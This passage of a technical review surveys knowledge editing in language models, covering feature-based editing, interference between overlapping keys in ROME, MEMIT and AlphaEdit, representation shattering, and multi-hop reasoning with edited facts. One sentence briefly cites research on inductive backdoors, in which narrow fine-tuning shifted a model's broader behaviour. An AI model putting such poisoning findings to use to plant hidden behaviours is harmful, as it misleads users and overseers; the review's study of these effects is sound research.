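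In *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), Chen, Cao and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google. For each fact, they set the most active features to zero, rebuilt the activation vector and measured how much of the correct answer's probability was lost. They did the same with knowledge neurons.

| | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the residual stream after the MLP | 85% | 84% |
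| Features of the MLP's activations | 73% | 78% |
| Neurons | 45% | 43% |

Removing a single feature from the residual stream lowered the probability by about 60%, roughly three times as much as removing a single neuron. The comparison is a little unequal, because the residual stream contains the output of all earlier layers and a neuron belongs to only one. But removing a feature of the MLP's own activations also lowered the probability much more than removing a neuron.

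Chen and colleagues also checked whether features stay inactive for unrelated facts, since a feature can have a large effect on one fact without being specific to it. They chose five relations, such as a person's employer and a region's official language, and varied the share of facts with these relations from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of facts fixed. The features associated with the five relations were strongly active for those facts and mostly inactive for others, but neurons showed no such separation.

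Chen and colleagues ran this test on whole relations rather than single facts because each fact activates only a few features, so two facts might appear separate by chance. A feature that responded to employers in general would pass their test, even though every fact about an employer would share it. The decoders that Christ and colleagues studied suggest that such sharing is common, at least for broad properties such as countries.

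Chen and colleagues then used features for editing, in a method called FeatureErase that removes private information from a model. They report that it erased more than neuron-based methods, held up better when the question was reworded and did less damage to the model's general abilities. But neuron-based editing is a weak baseline, and a model can keep its general abilities while losing other facts about the person whose information was erased. If a feature stands for a property that many people share, removing it could also affect that property for the others.

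## How an edit disturbs facts about other subjects

Facts about one subject share a key, so an edit to one can damage another. A single ROME edit leaves most facts about other subjects, which have different keys, unchanged. But after 1,000 ROME edits in a row, the models that Yang and colleagues tested could answer almost no questions about the edited subjects or any others.

Researchers have proposed two explanations. The keys for unrelated facts may overlap slightly, so that each edit disturbs every other fact a little. The vectors for related entities, such as the months of the year, may also form a structure that an edit to one entity can distort.

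### Why keys overlap

A space with $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another. A network with three neurons can therefore represent three features without overlap, but a fourth requires superposition. The best arrangement of six directions in three dimensions puts them along the six long diagonals of an icosahedron, where the cosine between any two is 0.45 or −0.45, compared with 0 for directions that don't overlap.

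Crowding matters much less in large spaces. When a space with $d$ dimensions holds far more than $d$ directions, the smallest possible typical (root-mean-square) cosine between two of them is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The keys that ROME uses in GPT2-XL have 6,400 dimensions, so this minimum is about $1/\sqrt{6400} = 0.0125$. A million keys could fit into that space with a typical overlap of about 1%.

Such overlaps do little harm in ordinary use, because a prompt activates only a few features at once. An edit does more harm because it permanently changes the matrix and so affects every later prompt whose key overlaps with the edited fact's key.

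The overlap that matters to an editor is the coefficient $p$ from the editing formula. Hu and colleagues rewrite it with "whitened" keys, $a = C^{-1/2}k$, which are the keys after a rescaling that makes them spread equally in all directions:

$$p(k_i, k_j) = \frac{k_i^{\top}C^{-1}k_j}{k_i^{\top}C^{-1}k_i} = \frac{a_i^{\top}a_j}{\|a_i\|^2} = \cos\theta_{ij}\,\frac{\|a_j\|}{\|a_i\|}.$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two whitened keys. If the keys have the same length, $p$ is the cosine of that angle. Otherwise, $p$ depends on which of the two facts the editor changes. In the first layer of GPT2-Small, for example, the overlap between "Mac OS X 10.1" and "Windows 8.1" is 0.94 in one direction and 0.82 in the other.

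### Adding up the disturbances

Suppose an editor makes $n$ edits in a row. Edit $i$ changes the value for its own key by $\delta_i = v_i - W_{i-1}k_i$, where $W_{i-1}$ is the matrix after the previous edits. By the single-edit formula, the edit also moves the value for any other key $k_j$ by $p(k_i, k_j)\,\delta_i$. Adding up all $n$ steps gives the total shift in fact $j$'s value, which Hu and colleagues call the interference term:

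$$W_n k_j - W_0 k_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i, k_j)\,\delta_i.$$

If an edit produced fact $j$, the sum includes only later edits. In a sequence of 1,000 edits, 999 therefore interfere with the first and none with the last.

For edits to a single layer, this is the exact change in the value that the matrix returns, because rewriting an MLP's output matrix doesn't change its input keys and $k_j$ stays the same. When MEMIT edits several layers, changes in earlier layers also alter the keys in later ones, and the formula leaves this out. The formula also doesn't show how far a value can move before the model's answer changes.

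### Overlap in real models

Hu and colleagues measured the overlap $p$ between pairs of facts, using 128 facts from CounterFact and 11 models, from GPT2-Small to Llama 2 13B. They found overlap in every layer of every model. Most values were close to zero, as was the average, but a few pairs overlapped far more than a bell curve would predict.

They conclude that models store facts as close to right angles as their limited space allows. The evidence for this is not very strong, because random directions would also be nearly at right angles, and whitening removes much of what the keys have in common. Before whitening, the keys in Llama 3 8B showed no tendency towards right angles. The heavy tails are more informative, since random directions would not produce them.

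Hu and colleagues compared models of different sizes using the kurtosis of their overlaps, which measures how much of the spread comes from rare extreme values. Kurtosis tended to rise with size in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, which they interpret as weaker superposition. But kurtosis doesn't depend on the width of a distribution, so multiplying every overlap by ten would leave it unchanged. Their lists of the most strongly overlapping pairs are more direct evidence. The 20th-largest overlap in the first layer was 0.61 in GPT2-Small, 0.53 in GPT2-Medium, 0.35 in GPT2-Large and 0.07 in GPT-J.

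Seven pairs of facts in GPT-J had an overlap of 1.00 in both directions. One pair concerned the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, both native speakers of Russian. Hu and colleagues infer that editing the first layer to make French Mayakovsky's native language would also change Bukovsky's to French. They attribute these overlaps to close relations between the facts, but the spelling of the names is a simpler explanation. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the embedding of the current token, and two names that end in the same token must have identical keys. Editing methods avoid this problem by changing later layers, where the vector at the last token can reflect the whole name.

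### The effect of 1,000 small overlaps

Suppose we edit 1,000 facts, changing each one's value by the same amount, and another fact has an overlap of 0.02 or −0.02 with each of them. If every edit pushes that fact's value in the same direction, the total shift is $1{,}000 \times 0.02 = 20$ times the size of one edit. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is $0.02 \times \sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 0.6$ times the size of one edit.

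| Number of edits | Shift if all push the same way | Typical shift with random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.63 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2 |

The total disturbance grows linearly with $n$ only if the overlaps mostly have the same sign and the edits push values in similar directions. If the edits write unrelated objects, their $\delta_i$ may point in many different directions, and the total will then grow more like the square root of $n$ even if every overlap is positive.

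Hu and colleagues state that interference accumulates linearly and tends towards infinity. Their formula doesn't imply this, and their finding that overlaps centre on zero suggests slower growth. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which they edited GPT-J with ROME until it forgot a set of unrelated facts. The model's confidence in those facts fell as the edits accumulated, but this could happen whether interference grew linearly or more slowly.

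The truth is probably somewhere in between. Even if overlaps average zero across all pairs, the average for an individual fact can differ from zero, and even a small bias will eventually outgrow the random part. Suppose that one fact's overlaps average 0.001 with a spread of 0.02, and that the edits push in similar directions. After $n$ edits, the bias contributes $0.001n$ times the size of one edit, and the random part contributes about $0.02\sqrt{n}$ times. The two are equal at 400 edits, but at 10,000 edits the bias contributes 10 times the size of one edit and the random part only about 2 times.

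Random overlaps of 0.02 also seem too weak to explain how quickly models collapse. Hu and colleagues report severe degradation after dozens or hundreds of edits with ROME or MEMIT, but with random overlaps of 0.02 it would take 2,500 edits to shift a value by one edit-size. The heavy tails may explain part of the difference, since a single edit with an overlap of 0.5 moves a value about as far as 625 edits with random overlaps of 0.02. The edits may also get larger, because each search for a new value starts from a model that earlier edits have damaged, and getting the right output from that model may take a bigger change.

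### Writing only in unused directions

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried in *AlphaEdit* to eliminate interference with existing facts by confining edits to directions that existing keys don't use.

To find these directions, they collect a matrix $K_0$ of 100,000 keys from Wikipedia and compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how far the keys extend along it. AlphaEdit keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.01 as the columns of a matrix $\hat{U}$ and forms the projection $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}$. Multiplying an update $\Delta$ by $P$ removes the part that would affect the sampled keys, so that

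$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 \approx WK_0.$$

If the eigenvalues were zero, the two sides would be exactly equal, and Fang and colleagues' proof that edits preserve old knowledge covers that case. But 100,000 keys probably extend at least slightly into all of the several thousand dimensions, so AlphaEdit has to work with directions that are nearly unused.

Because the projection already protects the old facts, AlphaEdit leaves them out of its objective and minimises

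$$\|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2.$$

The first term installs the new facts, with keys $K_1$ and values $V_1$. The second keeps the update small, and the third preserves the facts added by earlier edits, whose keys are the columns of $K_p$.

A memory with three weights can illustrate the projection's drawback. Suppose the editor must protect the answers for the keys (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so it can change only the third weight. To raise the answer for (1, 1, 1) by 2, the editor can add 2 to that weight. The same increase for (1, 1, 0.1) would require adding 20, which could greatly change the answer for any unprotected key that uses the third weight. AlphaEdit's penalty on large updates would block most of that change, so the edit would fail. AlphaEdit therefore needs each new fact's key to lie partly outside the directions that existing keys use. The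 earlier two-weight memory has no unused directions because its three keys span both dimensions.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in Llama 3 8B, in successive batches, and then tested all of them:

| Editor | Edited prompts | Rewordings | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3% | 67.8% | 46.6% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
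| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

The models edited with ROME and MEMIT had lost almost all ability to tell the right answer from the wrong one for neighbouring subjects, since random guessing would score 50% on this test. AlphaEdit did much better but still lost 21.6 points. It protects the sampled keys, but the neighbours' keys may extend further into the directions that it uses.

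Collapse also depends on the model. In GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.6% on the edited prompts and 63.6% on neighbouring subjects after the same number of edits.

### How long the protection lasts

Suresh and Hariharan repeated these experiments with the original AlphaEdit code. Their results for 2,000 edits closely matched the published scores on edited prompts, rewordings and neighbouring subjects in Llama 3 8B, GPT2-XL and GPT-J.

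Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce the published scores for the quality of generated text. On Llama 3 8B, for example, the score for how well the text fitted the new fact was 3.4 instead of 32.4. They found a likely fault in the code that generates the text, and working around it brought the unedited models closer to the published scores. But the edited models still wrote incoherent text, and the researchers could not tell whether the edits or the remaining code caused this. CounterFact's main scores would not reveal such a problem because they only compare probabilities.

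AlphaEdit also worked on three newer models, Qwen2.5-3B and the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, but failed on Gemma-2 2B and Phi-3. Gemma-2 normalises the output of each MLP before adding it to the residual stream, which may change the value an edit writes. The test may not have measured Phi-3's knowledge properly, because even before any edits the model ranked the false object above the true one in 46% of cases, compared with 8% to 22% for the other models.

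Suresh and Hariharan then continued to 10,000 edits in four models:

| Model | Edited prompts, 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits | Neighbouring subjects, 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% | 66.5% | 46.7% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% | 69.0% | 49.5% | 52.9% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% | 66.1% | 51.3% | 51.8% |
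| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% | 75.7% | 51.4% | 62.2% |

All four models scored at about chance after 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suggest the edits may have used up the available directions, which is plausible for GPT2-XL. A matrix that takes keys of 6,400 numbers can return exact target values for at most 6,400 independent keys, and AlphaEdit confines its edits to part of that space. Spreading edits over several layers raises this limit but does not remove it.

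This explanation does not fit GPT-J. The edits were cumulative, so a model that had lost its first 5,000 new facts would have had to regain nearly all of them while learning 5,000 more. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. Until someone settles this, 5,000 edits shouldn't be taken as a firm limit.

Independent evidence points to serious damage in Llama 3 8B. By 10,000 edits, its scores had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests but answers harmless ones, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan still found that AlphaEdit degraded models more gradually than the earlier methods had in Fang and colleagues' tests.

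### When related entities form a structure

The interference formula doesn't account for whether two entities are related, but models often arrange the vectors of related entities in a pattern. In Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, the vectors for the 12 months form a ring in calendar order. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens to such patterns when an editor changes a fact.

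The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in three circles. Each circle contains all the entities in a different random order. Each also has eight relations, one for each position up to four places away in either direction, for 24 in total. For example, one fact is which entity is three places clockwise from entity 8 in the second circle. The training texts were random walks along these relations, so the model never saw a whole circle at once.

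Before any edits, the model recalled between 94% and 99% of the facts, depending on the circle. It was just as accurate on facts that were missing from the training data but could be inferred by reversing a relation. It correctly answered 79% to 94% of unseen questions that combined two relations. Nishi and colleagues plotted the model's internal vectors and found rings that matched the circles, so the model had learned the overall arrangement as well as the individual facts.

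They then used ROME and other editors to replace the object of a fact with an entity one to four places away from the correct one. After each edit, they tested the edited circle, a second circle from which the editor could draw facts to preserve, and a third that played no part in the edit. Facts about the third circle are logically independent of the edit, so they can be used to test whether one fact can be changed without disturbing others. The table shows the drop in recall on this third circle, in percentage points.

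| Editor | New object 1 place away | 2 places | 3 places | 4 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| MEMIT | 1.2 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.9 | 47.5 | 59.6 | 66.1 |
| PMET | 1.0 | 43.4 | 44.3 | 52.7 |

The damage grows with the distance, but most of the increase occurs between one place and two. At two places, even AlphaEdit cut the model's recall by about half on a circle unrelated to the edit. Recall also fell, by about 22 points, when Nishi and colleagues used ROME to correct facts that the model had learned wrongly.

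Nishi and colleagues call the effect "representation shattering". They propose that an edit has to distort the ring to move an object to its new place, and that a longer move needs more distortion. To measure it, they compute the distances between the vectors of all pairs of entities before the edit ($D$) and after it ($D_*$), and calculate

$$R = \frac{\|D_* - D\|_F}{\|D\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $R$ is zero if every distance stays the same. Among the corrective edits, $R$ accounted for 90.5% of the variance in lost accuracy.

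That is a strong correlation, but $R$ can also be high when the ring survives. If an edit doubled every distance, $R$ would be 1 and the ring would still be intact. $R$ also tracks the damage less closely across editors. With the new object two places away, MEMIT's distortion on the third circle was about a third of ROME's (7.5 against 21.9), but its loss of recall was more than three quarters of ROME's.

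Ordinary overlap between keys may explain much of this damage. If an edit mainly distorted one circle's ring, it should harm facts about that circle most. But when the new object was three places away, ROME lowered the model's score by 77.1 points on the edited circle and 76.1 on the independent one. The model also had to represent 2,048 entities with residual stream vectors of only 24 numbers. If its MLP had the usual width of four times that, its keys had 96 numbers, which implies a typical overlap of about $1/\sqrt{96} \approx 0.1$.

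The interference formula might explain why distance matters. The overlap $p$ depends only on the keys, but the change $\delta$ also depends on the new object. If a more distant object needs a larger $\delta$, the edit disturbs every overlapping fact more. The ring would then affect how large an edit has to be, while the overlaps would determine which other facts it damages.

### Months and cities in larger models

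Nishi and colleagues also tested ordinary language models. They used MEMIT to make 36 false edits about months in Llama 3 8B Instruct, in batches of four. The correct completion of "January is followed eight months later by the month of" is September, and the edits changed it to August, July or June. As the new answers moved further from the correct month, the ring formed by the model's representations of the months became more distorted, and its score on MMLU-Redux, a reasoning benchmark, gradually fell. The ring also became more distorted in Mamba 2.8B, which has an architecture without attention.

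This is evidence that an edit's distance from the truth matters in larger models too, but the ring may not be the reason. The 36 edits all concern the same skill and contradict much of what the model has learned about counting months. Comparing them with equally large edits to entities that don't form a ring would be more informative.

In another test, Nishi and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT2-XL, moving each of 25 European cities to a different country. They compared moving each city to the closest and the furthest country in the model's representation, where Spain, for example, was closer to Paris than the United Kingdom was. Moving a city to the furthest country distorted the vectors about 15% more on average. The effect is in the predicted direction but much smaller than in the artificial world.

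### Facts stored as positions

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, compare two ways in which a model could memorise the links of a graph. Each entity $u$ has a vector $\Phi(u)$, and the model gives every pair of entities a score that should be high if they are linked:

$$\text{associative: } \Phi(u)^{\top}W\,\Phi(v), \qquad \text{geometric: } \Phi(u)^{\top}\Phi(v).$$

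In an associative memory, the entities' vectors are nearly perpendicular and carry no information about the links. The matrix $W$ stores the links as a sum, with one term per link. An editor can remove a link by subtracting its term, which hardly affects the other scores. ROME is based on a similar model of memory.

A geometric memory stores links only in the positions of its vectors, so there is no separate term to subtract for each link. Suppose entity A is at (1, 0), B at (0.8, 0.6) and C at (0.6, 0.8). A's score is 0.8 with B and 0.6 with C. Moving A to (0, 1) swaps these two scores, which may be what the editor wants. But if D is at (0.6, −0.8), its score with A also changes, from 0.6 to −0.8. Moving A can affect any fact that mentions A, including facts about other subjects in which A is the object.

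Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested which kind of memory models learn, using a graph in which many paths of equal length lead out from one root. They trained a transformer to memorise the individual links in both directions and to write out the full path from the root to some of the endpoints. The model then correctly wrote out the paths to the remaining endpoints, even on very large graphs.

Choosing the right first step would be very difficult with an associative memory, which works like a look-up table. The model must know which path the endpoint is on, so it would have to chain together as many look-ups as the path has links. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the time needed to learn this should grow exponentially with the length of the path. In a geometric memory, the vectors can reflect how far apart two entities are in the graph, even if the training data never link them directly.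 The model can then find the right path by comparing positions, which is much easier. Noroozizadeh and colleagues saw this kind of arrangement in transformers and in Mamba, even when a look-up table would have been just as compact.

"Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why" suggests that geometric memory may limit knowledge editing and cites representation shattering as an example, but it doesn't test this directly. Its evidence about reasoning comes from artificial graphs, and a simpler model arranged its entities more geometrically than transformers did. It is still unknown how much of a language model's knowledge about people and places is stored geometrically.

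Training on a narrow set of facts can also have much broader effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that training a model on outdated bird names made it answer unrelated questions as if the present were the nineteenth century.

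## How stored facts take part in reasoning

An edit can fail through interference, which changes answers that should have stayed the same, or by leaving in place old answers that should have changed along with the fact. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, give the example of an edit that moves Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model names Hartford as the capital of Spain, but it still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship.

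Multi-hop questions, such as "What is the capital of Picasso's country?", chain two or more facts. A model might have stored the answer to this question as a separate fact, which would need its own edit. Or it might work out that the country is Spain and then look up Spain's capital. In that case, one edit could correct every answer that depends on Spain's capital, but only if the model always looks it up in the same place.

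### Tests of an edit's consequences

Zhong and colleagues built the multi-hop questions in MQuAKE from chains of two to four triples, with the object of each triple serving as the subject of the next. They kept only chains whose individual facts GPT-J could recall. One chain links the film *WALL-E* to its creator, Andrew Stanton, then to his employer, Pixar, and then to Pixar's headquarters in Emeryville. Two edits make James Watt the film's creator and move the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The model should then output "Beijing" when asked where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters.

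The table shows GPT-J's results on 3,000 such questions, with a fresh copy of the model for each. The last column shows the results when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Editor | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
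| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The scoring was generous, since a model passed if it answered any one of three versions of the question correctly. The unedited model still scored only 40.5%, even though it could recall every fact involved. That makes 40.5% a fairer standard for the editing methods than 100%, but they fell far short of it. MEMIT wrote nearly all the new facts into the model, but the model could use them in very few chains of reasoning.

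Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested a wider range of consequences with a benchmark of 5,000 edits called RippleEdits. One edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Four of the benchmark's six tests check for changes that should follow:

- Carminowe should now have Prince as a sibling.
- The professions of Prince's siblings should include Carminowe's.
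- The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should include Carminowe.
- The edit should also hold for "Prince Roger Nelson".

The other two tests check that the edit doesn't remove Prince's existing sister or change his mother. Cohen and colleagues tried three editors on five models and found poor results on most of the six tests. Larger models did better, while edits to well-known entities caused more logical errors. The best method put the new fact in the prompt and changed no weights.

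*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that generates its tests automatically. It searches a knowledge graph for rules that the graph's triples tend to follow, then uses a language model to write questions based on those rules. Answers were scored out of 100 for word overlap with the right answer. After fine-tuning, GPT2-large scored 24.6 on edited facts but only 0.5 on the derived questions. GPT2-medium edited with ROME scored 16.4 on edited facts and 8.7 on the derived questions.

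This adds little to the earlier evidence, because the researchers tested only GPT-2 models and most of the edits failed. Some of the rules are also only tendencies. For example, spouses usually share a citizenship, so an edit that makes the actress Valerie Hobson Australian is supposed to make her husband Australian too. Editing knowledge neurons in GPT2-XL gave the reverse pattern, with scores of 1.3 on edited facts and 14.3 on derived questions. Edits that rarely change the targeted fact cannot have many consequences, although Moteu Ngoli and colleagues consider this result promising. The model may have been able to answer the derived questions before the edits, since one sample question is about Carl Sagan's occupation.

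### Whether models store consequences or compute them

A test of whether models combine facts needs questions whose answers they are unlikely to have memorised. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) used questions such as "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

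Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in late 2025, correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones, while GPT-4 answered 9.7% and 3.9%. Hardly anyone will have written about the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death, so Gemini most likely combined the two facts while processing the question. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised its two-hop score from 46% to 60%. These numbers carry no information about the answer but give the model more tokens over which to compute, which should help little if it were retrieving a stored answer. Google offers no way to turn off Gemini's reasoning, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores.

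Models can compute some consequences of stored facts while answering a question, but unreliably. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorted MQuAKE questions, which chain several facts together, by whether the model could recall each fact separately. Llama 3 8B answered only 48% of the chained questions correctly when it could recall every fact involved, and GPT-J only 33%.

Models can struggle to combine facts even when the prompt supplies them, so part of the difficulty is separate from how they store facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) put all the necessary facts in the prompt. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three more linked people born in the same year, and the question asked for a year. None of the tested models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, and the best reached about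 50%. A wrong answer after an edit may therefore come from a failure to combine facts rather than from a missing fact.

A model can also answer a chained question correctly without combining the separate facts. It might complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" with "Yoko Ono" only because the song and Ono often appear together in text. That association in effect stores the conclusion directly, so editing the model's stored fact about Lennon's marriage could leave it intact.

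### One question through the layers

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude such shortcuts before tracing how models answer two-hop questions. They started with 82,020 questions and dropped any that a model could answer from an incomplete version, such as "The spouse of *Imagine* is". The full question is "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", which requires the model to get from *Imagine* to John Lennon, the "bridge entity", and from Lennon to Yoko Ono.

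They used a method called Patchscopes to see when each name becomes available. It takes a vector from the model's run on the question and inserts it into the model's run on a second prompt, which lists a few names with a short description of each and ends with a placeholder. The inserted vector replaces the placeholder's vector, and the model continues the text. If the model writes about John Lennon, the vector contained enough information to identify him.

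The table gives the average layer at which this first worked, for questions the models answered correctly. The researchers looked for Lennon at the last token of "Imagine" and for Ono at the last token of the prompt.

| Model | Number of layers | Bridge entity (Lennon) | Final answer (Ono) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
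| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge entity appears before the answer on average, though in the largest model the gap is less than four of its 80 layers. The averages leave out many questions, because Patchscopes found the bridge entity in only 46% to 75% of these cases.

This order suggests why a model can store both facts and still get the chained question wrong. A transformer runs through its layers once, and by the time it has identified Lennon, it may have passed the layers that could have supplied his wife's name. Biran and colleagues tested this by taking a vector from a later layer, inserting it at the same token in an earlier layer, and letting the run continue from there. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had failed, at least one of the many layer combinations they tried produced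 the right answer. Counting any success makes that figure an upper bound, but it indicates that the second fact was often in the model, in layers that the original run had passed before it could use them.

The second hop also seems to use different components from single-fact recall. Geva and colleagues found that, for single facts, attention usually extracts the answer from the subject's vector. In all six models tested on two-hop questions, MLPs at the last token promoted the answer more often than attention did when the model answered correctly. Zhang, Li and colleagues found something similar in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Information about the bridge entity peaked at layers 15 to 17 of the last token, and information about the answer at layers 21 to 24. Removing the bridge entity from the vectors at layers 17 to 19 made the answer less likely, but removing an irrelevant word did not.

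Longer chains may not always proceed one hop at a time. In four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, Liu, Liu and colleagues could decode the final answer at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge entity at the subject only from layer 5.6. They propose that early layers recall many loosely related possibilities and that later attention layers select among them. An early trace of the answer might therefore be only a guess based on the question's wording. They did not find this reversed order in two-hop questions, so their result does not contradict Biran and colleagues'.

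### Editing one fact at two depths

If the second hop reads from later layers, an edit to early layers should work when the edited fact comes first in a chain and fail when it comes second. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this on GPT-J with PMET, a variant of MEMIT. After the edit to Spain's capital, the new fact comes first in a question about the mayor of Spain's capital and second in a question about the capital of the country where Barcelona is located.

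| | Edited fact comes first | Edited fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 50.6% | 41.7% |
| After editing with PMET | 64.3% | 2.9% |

The difference is very large, and weak chaining cannot explain it, because the unedited model handled both kinds of question about equally well.

The editing method IFMET writes each fact into the model twice. To change Spain's capital, for example, the first edit changes early MLPs using the prompt "The capital city of Spain is". The second changes deeper MLPs using a prompt that refers to Spain indirectly, through Barcelona. On 3,000 MQuAKE questions with written reasoning, IFMET scored 31.0%, compared with 17.0% for PMET. When the edited fact came late in the chain and the model answered without written reasoning, the score rose from 6.5% to 33.4%.

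On a smaller set of questions, the researchers removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Multi-hop questions | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| PMET | 15.9% | 88.2% |
| IFMET | 28.4% | 99.6% |
| Second edit only | 23.1% | 66.6% |
| Direct prompt for both edits | 17.7% | 100.0% |
| Both edits in early layers | 15.1% | 99.6% |

Most of the improvement disappears unless the second edit uses both a chained prompt and deeper layers. However, the main scores may overstate IFMET's performance. The researchers built the chained prompts from the benchmark's own triples, so some edits may have used chains close to those in the test.

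Hase and colleagues' warning also applies to IFMET, whose success in deeper layers does not prove that the old fact was stored there. PMET's failure is better evidence, because it shows that changing the early layers left intact whatever produced "Madrid" in the chained question. This result goes further than Hochman and colleagues' discovery of alternative recall paths, because those paths might play no part in ordinary answers.

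### Why a fact may be missing from later layers

Training does not necessarily give a model a usable copy of each fact at both depths. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) studied this in small transformers trained on artificial facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of data to examine the mechanism in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They linked each entity to randomly chosen others through 20 relations and trained an eight-layer model on all the individual facts.

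Some of these facts also appeared in two-hop training questions, and the rest appeared only alone. The researchers then tested the model on new two-hop questions:

| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Also seen in chains | Also seen in chains | Perfect after long training |
| Seen only alone | Also seen in chains | Partial success, later in training |
| Also seen in chains | Seen only alone | Near chance |
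| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near chance |

The model failed on two-hop questions whenever the second fact had appeared only on its own in training. Neither missing facts nor a general inability to combine them explains this, because the model could recall every fact and answered some other two-hop questions perfectly.

The first hop did not cause the problem. At layer 5, the researchers replaced the bridge entity's vector with one for the same entity from a different fact. Late in training, the model still gave the right answer, even when the replacement came from a fact it had seen only on its own. The model had evidently learned to represent an entity in much the same way regardless of which fact led to it.

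The problem was in the upper layers. When the model answered a question about a single fact, the lower layers had found the object by layer 5. The upper layers only had to convert the object's vector into an output, and a single matrix could approximate everything they did. In a two-hop question, the upper layers received the bridge entity's vector and had to look up another fact about it. They had never learned to do this for facts that appeared alone.

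Two remedies support this explanation. In one, the researchers trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, presenting the entity and relation as internal vectors instead of words. The model then did much better on the questions it had failed, although this training contained no two-hop examples. In the other, they made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so the model ran through the same layers twice. This model learned to answer all four kinds of question. Evidently, a single stored copy of a fact can serve both hops if the model can access it a second time.

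These are small models with artificial facts, but larger models show a related pattern. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they had learned in ordinary training. An edited fact resembles an invented one because the model acquires it late and usually from a single statement. The model may therefore be more likely to use an edited fact in a chain of reasoning when it learned all the other facts in ordinary training.

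### One direction, one language or one form

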